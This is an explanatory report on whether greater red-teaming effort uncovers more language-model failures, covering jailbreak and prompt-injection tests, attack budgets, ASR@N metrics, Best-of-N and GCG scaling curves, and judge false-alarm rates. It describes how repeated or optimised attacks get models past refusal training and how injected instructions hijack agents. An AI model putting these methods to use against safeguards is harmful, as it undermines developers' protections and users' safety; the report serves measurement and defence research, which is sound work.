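# Whether greater red-teaming effort reliably uncovers more failures in language models

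## What counts as red-teaming effort, and what counts as a failure?

Red-teaming a language model means attacking it to find out where it fails. A language model is a program, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude, that produces text in reply to text, and its developer usually trains it to refuse certain requests. Red-teamers look for inputs that get past this training, so that the developer can fix the weakness or at least learn how large it is. The name comes from the US military, which by the 1960s used "red team" for the side that modelled the Soviet Union's behaviour. Computer security specialists later adopted the term. This report asks whether red-teamers reliably find more failures when they try harder.

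Whether more red-teaming effort uncovers more failures depends on what counts as effort and what counts as a failure, and the field has settled neither. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), examined six red-teaming exercises, most of them run by companies, and 104 research papers, and found no agreed definition of the activity. Some organisations ran a single round and others ran several. One team looked for risks to national security, while others had a brief as broad as "harmful" behaviour. Crowdworkers typically spent 30 to 50 minutes on a task, whereas two of the exercises with expert testers lasted six to seven months. None of the public reports on the six exercises gave the full cost. Readers can therefore infer very little about the effort involved from a developer's statement that it has red-teamed a model.

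### Attacker, target and judge

Most tests have the same structure. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a chain: an attacker writes an input, a target responds, and a judge marks the response 1 if the target failed or 0 if it did not. The attacker and the judge can each be a person, a program or another model. The target is the model alone or the model together with its defences, such as a filter that screens incoming text. The testers also need a list of tasks that the attacker should try to make the target do.

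Suppose a developer has trained a chatbot never to reveal a certain code word. A tester writes to the chatbot as any user could, and a small program checks each reply for the word. If the word appears, the tester has found a jailbreak, which is an input that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. Real tests use harmful requests instead of a code word, so searching for a word is no longer a good way to judge the replies.

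Prompt injection, by contrast, targets AI agents, which are models that act through tools such as an email account. The attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, describes such a test in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025). A user in a simulated office gives the agent an ordinary job, and some of the data the agent opens while doing it contains an instruction from a stranger. In the mildest version, the instruction is to send an innocuous email to an untrusted recipient, and the attack succeeds if the agent sends it.

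In a jailbreak, the user works against the model's designer, while in a prompt injection, an outsider works against the user. This difference affects what should count as a failure. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *PIPETTE* that a model can respond to a jailbreak by refusing, but an agent under injection should ignore the planted instruction and still finish the user's task. If the agent stops instead, the attacker gains nothing, so the usual score records no failure even though the task is unfinished.

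### What an attacker can spend

"Effort" covers at least seven things:

- attempts, the finished attacks that the attacker submits for scoring on each task
- optimisation steps, the rounds of revision that go into an attack before the attacker submits it
- computation, which includes all the trial queries along the way
- feedback, or how much the attacker sees of the target's reactions
- knowledge of the defence
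- the ability of the attacker, whether a person or a model
- human hours and money

An attack budget is a limit on the attempts, computation, hours or money an attacker may use. Attack strength is how well the attack method works at a given budget. Effort is not a single quantity, because an attacker can increase almost any of these without changing the others.

A comparison of two jailbreak methods on one of Meta's Llama 2 models illustrates the difference between steps and attempts. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, re-examined a 2023 experiment in which one method scored 89% and the other 31%. The lower-scoring method, GCG, tunes a string of characters appended to the request. It ran for 500 optimisation steps on each request and then got a single response for the judge to score. The other method used no optimisation steps. It left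 the request unchanged and drew eight responses under each of 49 settings of the model, 392 in all, from which a scoring program picked the most promising. Because GCG had one attempt per request and the other method had 392, the gap between 89% and 31% does not show which method is better.

Computation gives yet another ranking, in which GCG took by far the greater effort. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, note that GCG queries the target 512 times at each of its 500 steps, or 256,000 times for one short string.

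CAISI measured the effect of designing new attacks separately from the effect of repeating existing ones. Its tests used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from October 2024, so the results are dated. In one experiment, red-teamers wrote new attacks specifically for this model. The strongest of these succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the strongest existing attack. In the other, CAISI left the attacks unchanged and tried each one 25 times on five tasks, which raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%.

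Attackers also differ in access and ability. Nasr and colleagues distinguish between attackers who can inspect the model's internal workings, those who see only the probabilities behind its output, and those who see only the finished text. Two attackers with the same hardware and number of attempts may therefore have very different chances of success. The researchers also observe that human experts routinely beat automated methods, though not all humans are equally strong. Their study gives the attacker a large amount of computation because they want to know whether a defence can fail at all, which is a separate question from how much an extra hour or an extra thousand queries would help.

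### Three ways to count failures

Three hypothetical attackers each make ten attempts at each of ten tasks. Ana breaks only two tasks, but does so on every attempt, using a different technique for each task. Ben breaks eight tasks once each, always with the same technique. Cleo breaks four tasks once each, with four different techniques.

| Attacker | Successful attempts (of 100) | Tasks broken at least once (of 10) | Distinct techniques that worked |
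|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 20 | 2 | 2 |
| Ben | 8 | 8 | 1 |
| Cleo | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Ana, Ben and Cleo each lead on one measure. Ana's matters most when an attacker gets only one try, for instance because the provider closes suspicious accounts, while Ben's matters when an attacker can try repeatedly. A developer who wants to know what to repair would probably learn most from Cleo, since Ben's eight successes may all come from one weakness.

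The standard figure in the literature, the attack success rate (ASR), can mean either the share of single attempts that succeed or the share of test tasks on which an attack succeeds (the first two columns). Chouldechova and colleagues call the name misleading because it suggests a share of attacks, while the published numbers usually reflect a share of goals met. A goal may count as met after one try or after hundreds, so a researcher can raise the ASR just by making the criterion easier. The variants also have no agreed names. In some papers "Top-1" means that at least one of many attacks worked on a given task, and in others it means the success rate of the single best attack across all tasks.

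A clearer notation, which Feng and colleagues use, puts the number of attempts into the name. For K tasks, let m(i) be 1 if at least one of N attempts on task i succeeds, and 0 if none does. Then

ASR@N = [m(1) + m(2) + … + m(K)] / K

or, strictly, the expected value of that share, since chance plays a part in every attempt. ASR@N is thus the share of tasks that the attacker breaks at least once within N attempts each. Ben's ASR@10 is 80%, although only 8% of his single attempts succeed. ASR@1 allows one attempt per task. If an attacker repeats an unchanging attack equally often on every task, ASR@1 and the success rate of single attempts estimate the same quantity.

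The number of attempts allowed can change which attack looks stronger. Feng and colleagues tested two methods against OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini on HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests. One method, which makes small random changes to the text of the request, did worse than the other at one attempt but had overtaken it by the fifteenth.

The last column of the table measures coverage, the number of distinct attack techniques that worked or distinct kinds of failure that a search found. Neither form of ASR captures this, because successes can add up without becoming more varied. Feffer and colleagues report that testers with little time kept returning to one area of risk because harmful outputs came easily there. Coverage is harder to define than the other two measures because someone has to decide when two attacks are the same. He and colleagues sort injections by how they override the user's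 instruction, so two texts with almost no words in common can count as the same strategy. A finer sorting would give a larger total from the same attacks. Any mistakes the judge makes affect all three measures.

### Two meanings of "adaptive"

A static attack is a set of texts written in advance that does not change in response to the target. The opposite is usually called "adaptive", but that word has two meanings. As He and colleagues note, machine-learning researchers use it for attackers who know the defence, while security researchers use it for attackers who refine their attempts by interacting with the target. It is clearer to call the first kind of attack defence-aware and the second feedback-driven.

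Defence-awareness and feedback can occur separately in an attack. Someone who reads a description of a filter, writes one text to get around it and sends it once has made a defence-aware attack with no feedback. A researcher who runs an off-the-shelf, general-purpose optimisation method against a defended model has feedback but no particular knowledge of the defence. Nasr and colleagues complain that much testing of defences goes no further than such methods or static attacks. They call for adaptive attackers, meaning people who change their strategy to counter the defence's design and also spend considerable resources, so their term combines several kinds of effort. By contrast, the "adaptive" attacks behind most of the remaining successes in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), a study of three Claude models, are feedback-driven.

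Some cases are borderline. CAISI's red-teamers developed new attacks against the target model on one set of user tasks, then tested them on another. The attacks were fixed by the time of the test, but the red-teamers had tailored them to that model.

Comparisons between static and feedback-driven attacks also tend to change more than one thing. In the tests by He and colleagues, the static attack gets one attempt per task and the feedback-driven attacks get about 250. If the feedback-driven attacks do better, some of the advantage may come from the extra attempts.

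### The claim in three versions

These distinctions divide the idea that greater effort finds more failures into three claims. In all three, the target, the list of tasks and the judge stay fixed.

1. Greater effort raises the share of single attempts that succeed.
2. Greater effort raises the share of tasks that the attacker breaks at least once.
3. Greater effort raises the number of distinct kinds of failure that the attacker finds.

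"Reliably" means more than a tendency. If the claim holds, someone who knows only that the effort went up can safely infer that the count of failures went up too, whatever the target. Both the tendency and the reliability claim need testing against each sort of effort, since the answers may differ. The reliability claim is partly true by definition when the extra effort is further attempts on the same tasks, because another attempt cannot remove a broken task from the count. The definition doesn't guarantee an increase from a cleverer attacker or a longer optimisation, and it leaves open whether any increase is large enough to matter.

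Developers rely on the claim when they decide whether a model has improved. In 2026, OpenAI reported that it had tested its GPT-6 Astra model by re-running jailbreaks from earlier testing and then starting new rounds with its latest automated attackers "to validate our improvements". That check is most useful if the latest attackers find at least what the older ones would have found. Many developers also train the model on the successful attacks. He and colleagues explain that developers do this because they assume a red-teamer with a higher ASR uncovers more vulnerabilities. This reasoning infers the third claim from the second, and their own experiments give reason to doubt that inference.

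Buyers use red-teaming results to choose between models. After a public competition with more than 250,000 attack attempts on 13 models, CAISI suggested in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* (2026) that such results can inform users about the risks of models they might adopt. What a buyer should conclude from a result depends greatly on the effort behind it. VentureBeat, a trade publication, highlighted a test of Claude Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface without safeguards, where prompt injection succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% with 200. For the newer Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives success rates of 0.1%, 0.7% and 1.0% at one, ten and fifteen attempts on a different benchmark. A buyer who compared the 0.1% with the 78.6% would be comparing results from different tests and different numbers of attempts.

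Regulators rely on the same inference. Feffer and colleagues counted eight mentions of red-teaming in the US executive order on AI of October 2023, which told federal agencies to write guidelines for it but did not specify what resources testers should have. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but red-teaming is still part of how companies comply with the law. Anthropic, for example, engages outside testers and uses their findings in its launch decisions, under the framework it uses to comply with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models.

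## Do more attempts with the same attack always find more failures?

The simplest way to increase red-teaming effort is to repeat the same attack. Extra attempts cannot lower the number of tasks broken if the larger budget includes every attempt in the smaller one, a single success is enough to break a task, and the judge's verdicts are not later changed. Some widely used tests do not meet all three conditions. Even in tests that do, the number of broken tasks may rise quickly, slowly or not at all.

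### Why a larger budget cannot do worse

Let s(i, j) be the judge's verdict on attempt j at task i, with 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. A task counts as broken if at least one verdict is 1, so its mark after N attempts is the largest verdict so far:

m(i, N) = max[s(i, 1), s(i, 2), …, s(i, N)]

Another attempt adds one number to the list, which cannot make the largest number in it smaller. So m(i, N+1) is at least m(i, N) for every task, and the total over all tasks cannot fall. This is true for any attack and any target, however the attempts turn out. But the total may not rise, since an attacker could make a million more attempts without breaking another task.

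The proof does not cover two separate runs. Suppose each attempt at a task has a 10% chance of success. A run of 10 attempts then has a 65% chance of at least one success, and a separate run of 20 has an 88% chance. In about 8% of such pairs, the short run succeeds and the long one fails. A tester with few tasks could therefore find fewer failures with the larger budget by chance. One way to avoid this is to do a single long run and calculate the results for smaller budgets from its records, as Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) did in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*.

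The guarantee also fails when only an attack's final output is judged. GCG normally draws one response from the target, using the string from its last step. If the string at step 300 would have worked but the string at step 500 does not, the longer optimisation has lost a success. Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, calculate that drawing this single response takes less than 0.01% of GCG's computation. They re-ran five attacks, including GCG, on four open-weight models (models whose internal parameters anyone can download), keeping the intermediate strings and drawing many responses. Shifting computation from optimisation to sampling raised the success rate by up to 37 percentage points without increasing total computation. They also found that many common optimisation methods barely changed how harmful the target's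 responses were, so for those methods extra draws were probably a better use of effort than extra steps.

Some extra attempts add nothing because they repeat earlier ones. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero, a model gives nearly the same reply to the same request every time. When Hughes and colleagues sent unaltered requests 500 times at temperature zero, the success rate hardly improved.

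Partial repetition is more common. For example, if half of all possible wordings of a request succeed 20% of the time and the other half never succeed, a randomly chosen wording has a 10% chance of success. Ten attempts with ten random wordings succeed at least once 65% of the time, but ten attempts with one random wording do so only 45% of the time, because half the time that wording cannot work. In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) studied this trade-off on five open-weight models by making many random variations of each request and drawing up to 300 responses to each variation. In Biroli's model, drawing another response to an old variation at first helps about as much as trying a new one, but later helps less. According to the fitted values, this change comes after about 2 to 15 responses, depending on the target.

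Finally, the count of failures can fall if reviewers revise the verdicts. Hughes and colleagues stopped trying a request once their automatic judge flagged a success, and people then reviewed the flagged responses. When a reviewer rejected one, they counted the request as unbroken again but did not resume the attack. This produced plateaus for two of the targets, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3, which wrongly suggested that the attack had reached its limit. Without such a review, the count is too high instead, because false positives accumulate as the number of responses grows. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) raises this problem.

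### How small chances add up

How fast the count rises depends on each task's chance of breaking. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent and p stays the same, the probability that all N of them fail is 1 − p multiplied by itself N times. The probability of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^N

Nguyen and colleagues give the example of an attack that works 1% of the time. With 90 attempts, it has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once, although each attempt still has only a 1% chance.

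The formula also shows why returns diminish. Attempt N+1 raises the probability of at least one success by p(1 − p)^N, because it matters only if the previous N attempts all failed. This gain is never negative, and for any p between 0 and 1 it shrinks with every attempt. If p is 0, the attack will never succeed, however many times it is tried.

Real test sets mix easy and hard tasks, which considerably changes the effect of more attempts. Suppose half the tasks have p = 0.1 and the other half have p = 0.001.

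| Attempts per task | Easier half broken | Harder half broken | All tasks broken (ASR@N) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.1% | 5% |
| 10 | 65% | 1% | 33% |
| 100 | nearly 100% | 10% | 55% |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 63% | 82% |

The first ten attempts break 33% of the tasks, and the next ninety add only 22 points. By then the easier half of the tasks have already broken, so all further gains come from tasks that break once in a thousand attempts. Another 900 attempts would add 27 points, so a tester who stopped at 100 might wrongly think the share of broken tasks had levelled off.

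The average success rate of single attempts is not enough to predict how ASR grows with more attempts. The average in the example is about 5%, and putting 5% into the formula for a single task gives an ASR@100 of 99%, while the true figure is 55%. The estimate is too high because the average doesn't show how many tasks are hard, and the hard tasks are the ones that matter at large budgets.

In the same example, extra attempts raise the share of tasks broken at least once from 5% to 82%, but they don't change the chance that any given attempt succeeds. If the attacker moves on from each task after breaking it, as most would, the share of attempts that succeed would fall from 5% with one attempt per task to about 0.25% with a limit of 1,000, because the attacker would make nearly all of the attempts on the hard half of the tasks.

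### The Best-of-N curves

Hughes and colleagues' December 2024 paper made repeated attempts a standard subject in jailbreak research. Their method, Best-of-N, makes small random changes to a request, sends it, and repeats this with new changes until the judge reports a success or the attempt limit is reached. It doesn't use the target's replies to choose the next changes, so it is close to simply repeating one attack. The team tested it on 159 requests from HarmBench, with up to 10,000 attempts at each.

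The method eventually succeeded on 89% of the requests with GPT-4o and 78% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Sending each request to Claude 3.5 Sonnet once, unchanged, had worked for 0.6% of them. Newer models have since replaced both, so these percentages are out of date, but the shape of the curves is still disputed.

On the Claude and GPT models, 53–71% of the eventual jailbreaks had appeared by the hundredth attempt, compared with only 22–30% on the Gemini models. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the first 100 attempts broke 41% of the requests, and the other 9,900 added 37 percentage points. On GPT-4o, 100 attempts per request broke half of them at a cost of $9.

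Success also depended partly on luck. When Hughes and colleagues re-sent an altered request that had worked once, it worked again only about 20% of the time. But the random changes did help. With 500 attempts, altered requests succeeded on several times as many tasks as unaltered requests sent repeatedly at the normal sampling temperature.

The researchers fitted their curves with the formula

−log(ASR@N) = aN^(−b)

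in which a and b are constants for each target. When the ASR is close to 100%, −log(ASR) is nearly equal to the share of tasks still unbroken. A relationship of this kind is a power law, which means that every tenfold increase in attempts multiplies the left-hand side by the same factor. If b were 0.3, for example, each tenfold increase would halve it.

Under a power law, finding the last failures takes far more attempts. The attack's success rates on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 41% at 100 attempts and 78% at 10,000, imply that b is about 0.28. If the law continued to hold, breaking 95% of the requests would take around three million attempts at each.

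Hughes and colleagues tested such forecasts by fitting the formula to the first 1,000 attempts and predicting the results at the end of the run, which was up to 10,000 attempts for text and 7,200 for images and audio. The predictions were off by 4.6 percentage points on average, and were consistently too low for the targets that broke most often. For some targets, including GPT-4o, the measured curve bent slightly below the power law, which means the attack succeeded more often than the formula predicted.

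The power law is puzzling at first sight because the formula for a single task does not produce one. The chance that all N attempts on one task fail is (1 − p)^N. Each extra attempt multiplies this chance by 1 − p, so it falls exponentially, which is eventually far faster than a power law. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) reanalysed data from Hughes and colleagues and found that the chance of every attempt failing did fall exponentially on each individual request, and that the power law appeared only in the average across requests.

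Their explanation extends the two-part example above to a whole range of difficulties. As N grows, the easy tasks break first, so the average depends increasingly on harder ones, which take more attempts to break. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that this produces a power law with exponent b when the density of tasks with success chance p is proportional to p^(b−1) for p close to zero. Under mild conditions the converse also holds, so a genuine power law implies that very hard tasks are distributed this way. Llama 3 8B, one of the original targets, failed faster than a power law because the attack succeeded on every request within the budget, so there were no extremely hard tasks to slow the average down.

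The shape of the curve therefore depends on the hardest tasks in the set. Three later studies differ in their assumptions about these tasks and in their forecasts.

### A fixed power law

Feng and colleagues assume that the success chances of the tasks follow a Beta distribution. This is a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, in which the density at a success chance θ is proportional to

θ^(α−1) (1 − θ)^(β−1)

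The constant α governs the low end. The smaller it is, the more tasks are close to unbreakable.

The forecast follows in two steps. A task with success chance θ is still unbroken after N attempts with probability (1 − θ)^N. Averaging this over the Beta distribution means multiplying the two expressions, which simply changes β to β + N in the exponent, and then adding up over all values of θ. The result is

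1 − ASR@N = Γ(α+β) Γ(β+N) / [Γ(β) Γ(α+β+N)]

where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial to fractions. For large N, the ratio Γ(β+N)/Γ(α+β+N) is very close to N^(−α). So the share of unbroken tasks falls as N^(−α), a power law whose exponent is the same α that describes the hard tasks.

With α = 0.4 and β = 4, values that Feng and colleagues use in a simulation, about 26% of tasks would be unbroken after 100 attempts and about 11% after 1,000. Each further tenfold increase in attempts would leave about 40% of the remaining tasks unbroken.

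α is useful in practice because it can be estimated from a small test. Feng and colleagues made 100 attempts per task, estimated α from the number of successes on each, and extended the curve from the measured ASR@100. They did this for the 159 HarmBench requests with every combination of three attacks, two targets (GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct) and two judges. Their predictions of ASR@1000 were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for a simpler baseline.

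The baseline puts each task's observed success rate directly into 1 − (1 − p)^N. A task that survived 100 attempts gets a p of zero, so its predicted chance of being broken stays at zero however large N is. A tester makes the same mistake by assuming that a task is unbreakable because it hasn't been broken yet. In the two-part example, about 90% of the hard tasks would show no success in 100 attempts, so the baseline would predict an ASR@1000 of about 55%, when the true value is 82%.

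Some of the twelve combinations were easy to predict. One attack had broken every task on Llama well before the end, so both methods were exactly right there. The new method's largest error was about six points. The test also extends the curve only tenfold, and Feng and colleagues caution that α and β apply only to a particular set of tasks and a particular attack, target and judge. A tester who changes any of these has to estimate α and β again.

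Different values of α and β also explain the reversal that Feng and colleagues saw on GPT-4.1-mini. ADV-LLM, a model trained to write strings that get requests past a target's refusals, was ahead at first, but random text changes had overtaken it by the fifteenth attempt. After 1,000 attempts, the random changes had succeeded on 93% of tasks and ADV-LLM on 75%.

For example, suppose one attack succeeds half the time on 30% of tasks and never on the rest, while another succeeds 5% of the time on every task. At one attempt, the first attack leads by 15% to 5%. By ten attempts, it has levelled off at about 30%, while the second has reached about 40%. A ranking of attacks at one attempt may therefore be a poor guide to which will find more failures over a long test. Nguyen and colleagues also saw the ranking of two other methods reverse when they changed both the number and the arrangement of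 attempts. These reversals don't contradict the guarantee, because it applies only to repeated attempts with the same attack.

### A switch to exponential growth

In *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026) compared repeated plain requests with repeated requests that included an optimised string. They call adding the string "prompt injection", but it is a jailbreak in the sense used here. They generated the strings with GCG and another method, AutoDAN, and tested models with 3 to 70 billion parameters.

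Without the strings, the share of unbroken tasks fell slowly, as a power law. With strong strings it fell much faster, roughly as

C N^(−ν) e^(−μN)

where C, ν and μ are constants. The last factor is exponential, and for large N it overwhelms the rest.

They again attribute the shape of the curve to the hardest tasks. If some tasks come arbitrarily close to being unbreakable, the share of unbroken tasks falls only as a power law. If a strong attack instead gives even the hardest task at least a chance h of breaking on each attempt, the share still unbroken after N attempts is at most (1 − h)^N, so the decline must become exponential. With h = 0.01, at most one task in 23,000 would survive 1,000 attempts.

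On this account, a stronger attack moves the curve upwards and also changes how much each extra attempt adds. The effect also depends on the target. Under attack, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model moved clearly away from the power law, while a much stronger OpenAI model, which Halder and colleagues label GPT-Turbo-4.5, stayed close to it. The slow regime may therefore be the realistic one against a well-defended model, even for an attacker with a good string.

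### No fixed law at all

Biroli disputes both findings. The study used up to 400 requests from AdvBench, another public set of harmful requests, and up to 10,000 random variations of each. Biroli made most of the variations by adding noise to the target's internal representation of the request, which requires access to the model. A smaller test with character changes like those of Hughes and colleagues gave results of the same form.

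If the share of tasks left unbroken followed a power law in the number of attempts, the exponent would be constant. Biroli measured it over short stretches of the curve and found that it rose from 0.1 at two attempts to more than 2 somewhere between 100 and 1,000, with no sign of leveling off. Doubling the attempts breaks about 7% of the remaining tasks when the exponent is 0.1 and three-quarters of them when it is 2.

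Biroli's own model replaces the Beta distribution with a log-normal one, in which the logarithm of the success chance follows a bell curve. This distribution has fewer extremely hard tasks than a Beta distribution, so the fall in failures keeps speeding up, and an attacker needs fewer attempts than under a fixed power law. If the model applied to the Claude 3.5 Sonnet results, the estimate of three million attempts for 95% would be too high.

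Biroli compared the two methods on two of Alibaba's Qwen models, fitting each method to the first 100 variations and using it to forecast results at 10,000. The log-normal forecasts of the unbroken share were typically off by a factor of about 1.2, while those from Feng and colleagues' method were off by a factor of 1.7 on one model and about 2 on the other.

Biroli attributes the exponential phase to the limited list of tasks. Once the attacker has broken nearly every task except the hardest, the average follows that one task, and the chance that any single task remains unbroken always falls exponentially with more attempts. In the two-part example, doubling the attempts from 1,000 to 2,000 cuts the unbroken share from 18% to 7%, but doubling from 5,000 to 10,000 cuts it from 0.3% to 0.002%, with the same target and attack.

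Biroli tested this idea by calculating the curve for random subsets of the requests. The exponential phase began later in larger subsets, as expected if the length of the list is the cause.

The weak point in these data is the main automatic judge. People who checked a sample of the responses agreed with only 14% of the failures it reported. They agreed with 79% of those reported by a stricter judge, and under that judge the exponent still rose and the forecasts were still accurate. The levels of the curves are therefore unreliable measures of harm, but the argument about their shape is stronger.

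### Where the three accounts conflict

Feng and colleagues' low error and Biroli's objection are more compatible than they look. On the smaller Qwen model, the two forecasts were equally accurate up to about 300 attempts. They diverged only when fewer than one task in a thousand remained unbroken, where even a twofold error in that fraction changes the ASR by less than a tenth of a percentage point. On the larger Qwen model, they diverged within a few hundred attempts, so the choice of method matters sooner. A tester forecasting from 100 attempts to 1,000 can probably use the simpler method. Biroli's evidence is a good reason not to trust a constant exponent for forecasts a hundred times beyond the data, though it comes from two fairly small models of one family.

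More fundamentally, Biroli disagrees with Halder and colleagues about what the exponential phase shows. Halder and colleagues take it as a sign that the attack has left no task safe, while Biroli attributes it to the number of tasks the tester used. Both mechanisms are mathematically sound, and they predict similar curves on a short list of tasks, because under either one a stronger attack makes the hardest task more likely to break and so makes the exponential phase start earlier.

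Testing longer lists of tasks would distinguish the two explanations. If the exponential phase starts after more attempts as the list grows, Biroli's explanation is right, whereas if it starts at the same point, the attack has given every task a minimum chance of success. Biroli ran this kind of test on subsets, but only for random variations. Biroli's model explicitly excludes iterative methods such as GCG and AutoDAN, which produced the strings in Halder and colleagues' study. Biroli has therefore shown that a short list can create an exponential phase, but not that it did so in that study.

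All three accounts let the share of broken tasks climb towards 100%, because none includes tasks that the attack can never break. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* treats repeated attempts at mathematics problems in the same way as repeated jailbreaks, and research on problem-solving offers an alternative to these accounts. *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) fits results on mathematics and coding tasks with a power law multiplied by a ceiling, the largest share of tasks the model could ever solve. A similar ceiling for jailbreaks would mean that repetition eventually stops finding new failures. It would be hard to detect, since a task with a one-in-a-million chance of breaking on each attempt would very likely remain unbroken after 10,000 attempts, as an unbreakable task would.

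### Computation as the budget

One attempt can require far more computation than another, so several studies measure effort in FLOPs, the number of elementary arithmetic operations an attack uses. The guarantee for repeated attempts does not automatically apply to added computation, which may go into refining a single attempt, so experiments have to test whether it helps.

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) reports the broadest of these experiments. The researchers attacked models from two families, Pythia and Qwen2.5, ranging from under 8 million to 14 billion parameters. Most of the targets were classifiers, which sort text into categories such as spam and legitimate email. An attack succeeded if it made the model misclassify an item it had previously classified correctly. The researchers used GCG, a second optimisation method called BEAST,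 and a crude attack that appended random strings until one worked.

Success rose smoothly with computation for all three attacks and across model sizes, both before and after adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the model and trains it on the successful attacks. But the same amount of computation achieved much less after this training. On the spam task, an attack on Pythia models that used a millionth of the computation needed for their original training succeeded on 50% of items before adversarial training and on under 10% after a small amount of it.

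When the defender doubled the computation used for adversarial training, the attacker needed less than double the computation to keep the same success rate. The attacker's advantage shrank as the models got larger, and Howe and colleagues suggest that it might eventually disappear.

These results support a dependable link between computation and failures found, but mainly for classifiers. A classifier's mistake is easy to recognise, without a judge having to decide whether a long answer is harmful. The researchers ran one test with harmful questions and generated answers, on Qwen2.5 models only, and describe its results as similar to the others. They also chose attacks that are easy to scale up, so the smooth curves for these three methods do not show that every attack improves when it runs for longer.

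Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran (2026), in *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models*, studied jailbreaks proper and found curves that flatten out. They compared four types of attack on a common scale of FLOPs: optimisation methods, methods in which a model rewrites its own prompts, methods that pick the best of many samples, and genetic algorithms, which combine and mutate earlier attempts. They summarised each attack's progress with a saturating exponential. In its simplest form, this is

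S(C) = S_max (1 − e^(−C/c))

where C is the computation spent, S_max is the ceiling and c sets the pace. Spending c brings the attack 63% of the way to its ceiling, and spending three times c brings it 95% of the way. Beyond that, additional computation buys almost nothing.

Under a power law, large budgets will go on finding failures, slowly, but if the curve saturates, the tester should switch to a different attack after a certain point. The two curves are hard to tell apart over a short range. The two-part example, for instance, seemed to level off at 100 attempts. The curves also describe different quantities here, since Wang and colleagues measure how one attack's success score changes as it uses more computation, while Hughes and colleagues count the tasks broken after many attempts. The observed flattening therefore doesn't prove that the remaining tasks are safe.

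The budget analysis in *ContextualJailbreak* (Rodríguez Béjar, Braghin and colleagues, 2026) also shows diminishing returns per attempt. The attack succeeded on 40% of tasks against gpt-oss:120B after 10 attempts, 74% after 50 and 90% after 100. A much smaller model had failed on every task by the tenth attempt.

Wang and colleagues found that results depended heavily on how the attacker used computation. Attacks that rewrite prompts in ordinary language tended to achieve more per FLOP than optimisation methods. Together with the gains Beyer and colleagues found from drawing more responses, this suggests that heavy use of computation is weak evidence of a thorough search. Misinformation was also typically easier to elicit than other kinds of harmful content, so a tester whose list contains many such requests will see quick early gains and then a long plateau, even if the attack and the target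 stay the same.

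## How much of the increase is produced by scoring and counting?

The number of tasks counted as broken can rise with effort even when the target never fails, because the judge may wrongly flag any extra response as a failure. Testers usually have only the judge's verdicts, so they cannot easily tell how much of the rise comes from these errors and how much from real failures.

### How false alarms add up

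A judge's false-alarm rate, f, is the share of harmless responses that it flags as failures. If its mistakes are independent, they add up by the same formula as real successes, with f in place of p. On a perfectly safe target, the probability that the judge reports at least one failure on a task within N attempts is

1 − (1 − f)^N

If a judge has a 1% false-alarm rate and each task gets 100 attempts, the judge will report a failure on 63% of tasks even if the target never fails.

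| Attempts per task | f = 0.1% | f = 1% | f = 5.8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1% | 6% |
| 10 | 1% | 10% | 45% |
| 100 | 10% | 63% | nearly 100% |
| 1,000 | 63% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

The last column uses a measured rate. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) tested six common judges on two sets of human-labelled responses. The most accurate, JADES, splits a harmful request into sub-questions and scores the response on each. It wrongly flagged 5.8% of the failed attacks as successful in one set and 3.9% in the other.

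These rates may be too high for a target that refuses nearly everything, since plain refusals are usually easy to recognise and one of Mu's sets contains no plain refusals. The mistakes may also not be independent. If a target repeats the same refusal and the judge is deterministic, every verdict will be the same, and extra attempts will add no false alarms. In practice, f probably varies by task, as does the chance of a real success.

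False alarms and real successes accumulate in the same way, so the shape of a curve doesn't show which of them a tester has measured. Chouldechova and colleagues calculate that an attack that works on 1% of attempts has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 attempts. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of responses would also produce a 98% success rate after 392 attempts, even if the attack never worked.

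False alarms distort results most when real successes are rare. Suppose a judge catches every real success but also wrongly flags 1% of failed attempts. If the attack works half the time, about 99% of the flagged responses are real successes. If it works once in 1,000 attempts, then 100,000 responses contain about 100 real successes and 1,000 false alarms, so only one flag in eleven is correct. The main reason to make many attempts is to find rare failures, so a judge accurate enough for a single-attempt test may be inadequate for a test with thousands of attempts.

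### Why the best of many responses is often a mistake

Many attacks generate a batch of responses and keep the one that a scoring program rates highest. A response can score high because it is harmful or because the program misjudged it. A larger batch is more likely to contain a badly misjudged response, and if the target model is safe, any response the program counts as harmful is a scoring error. Some attacks also use the score to guide the search, which steers them towards responses the program misjudges as well as harmful ones.

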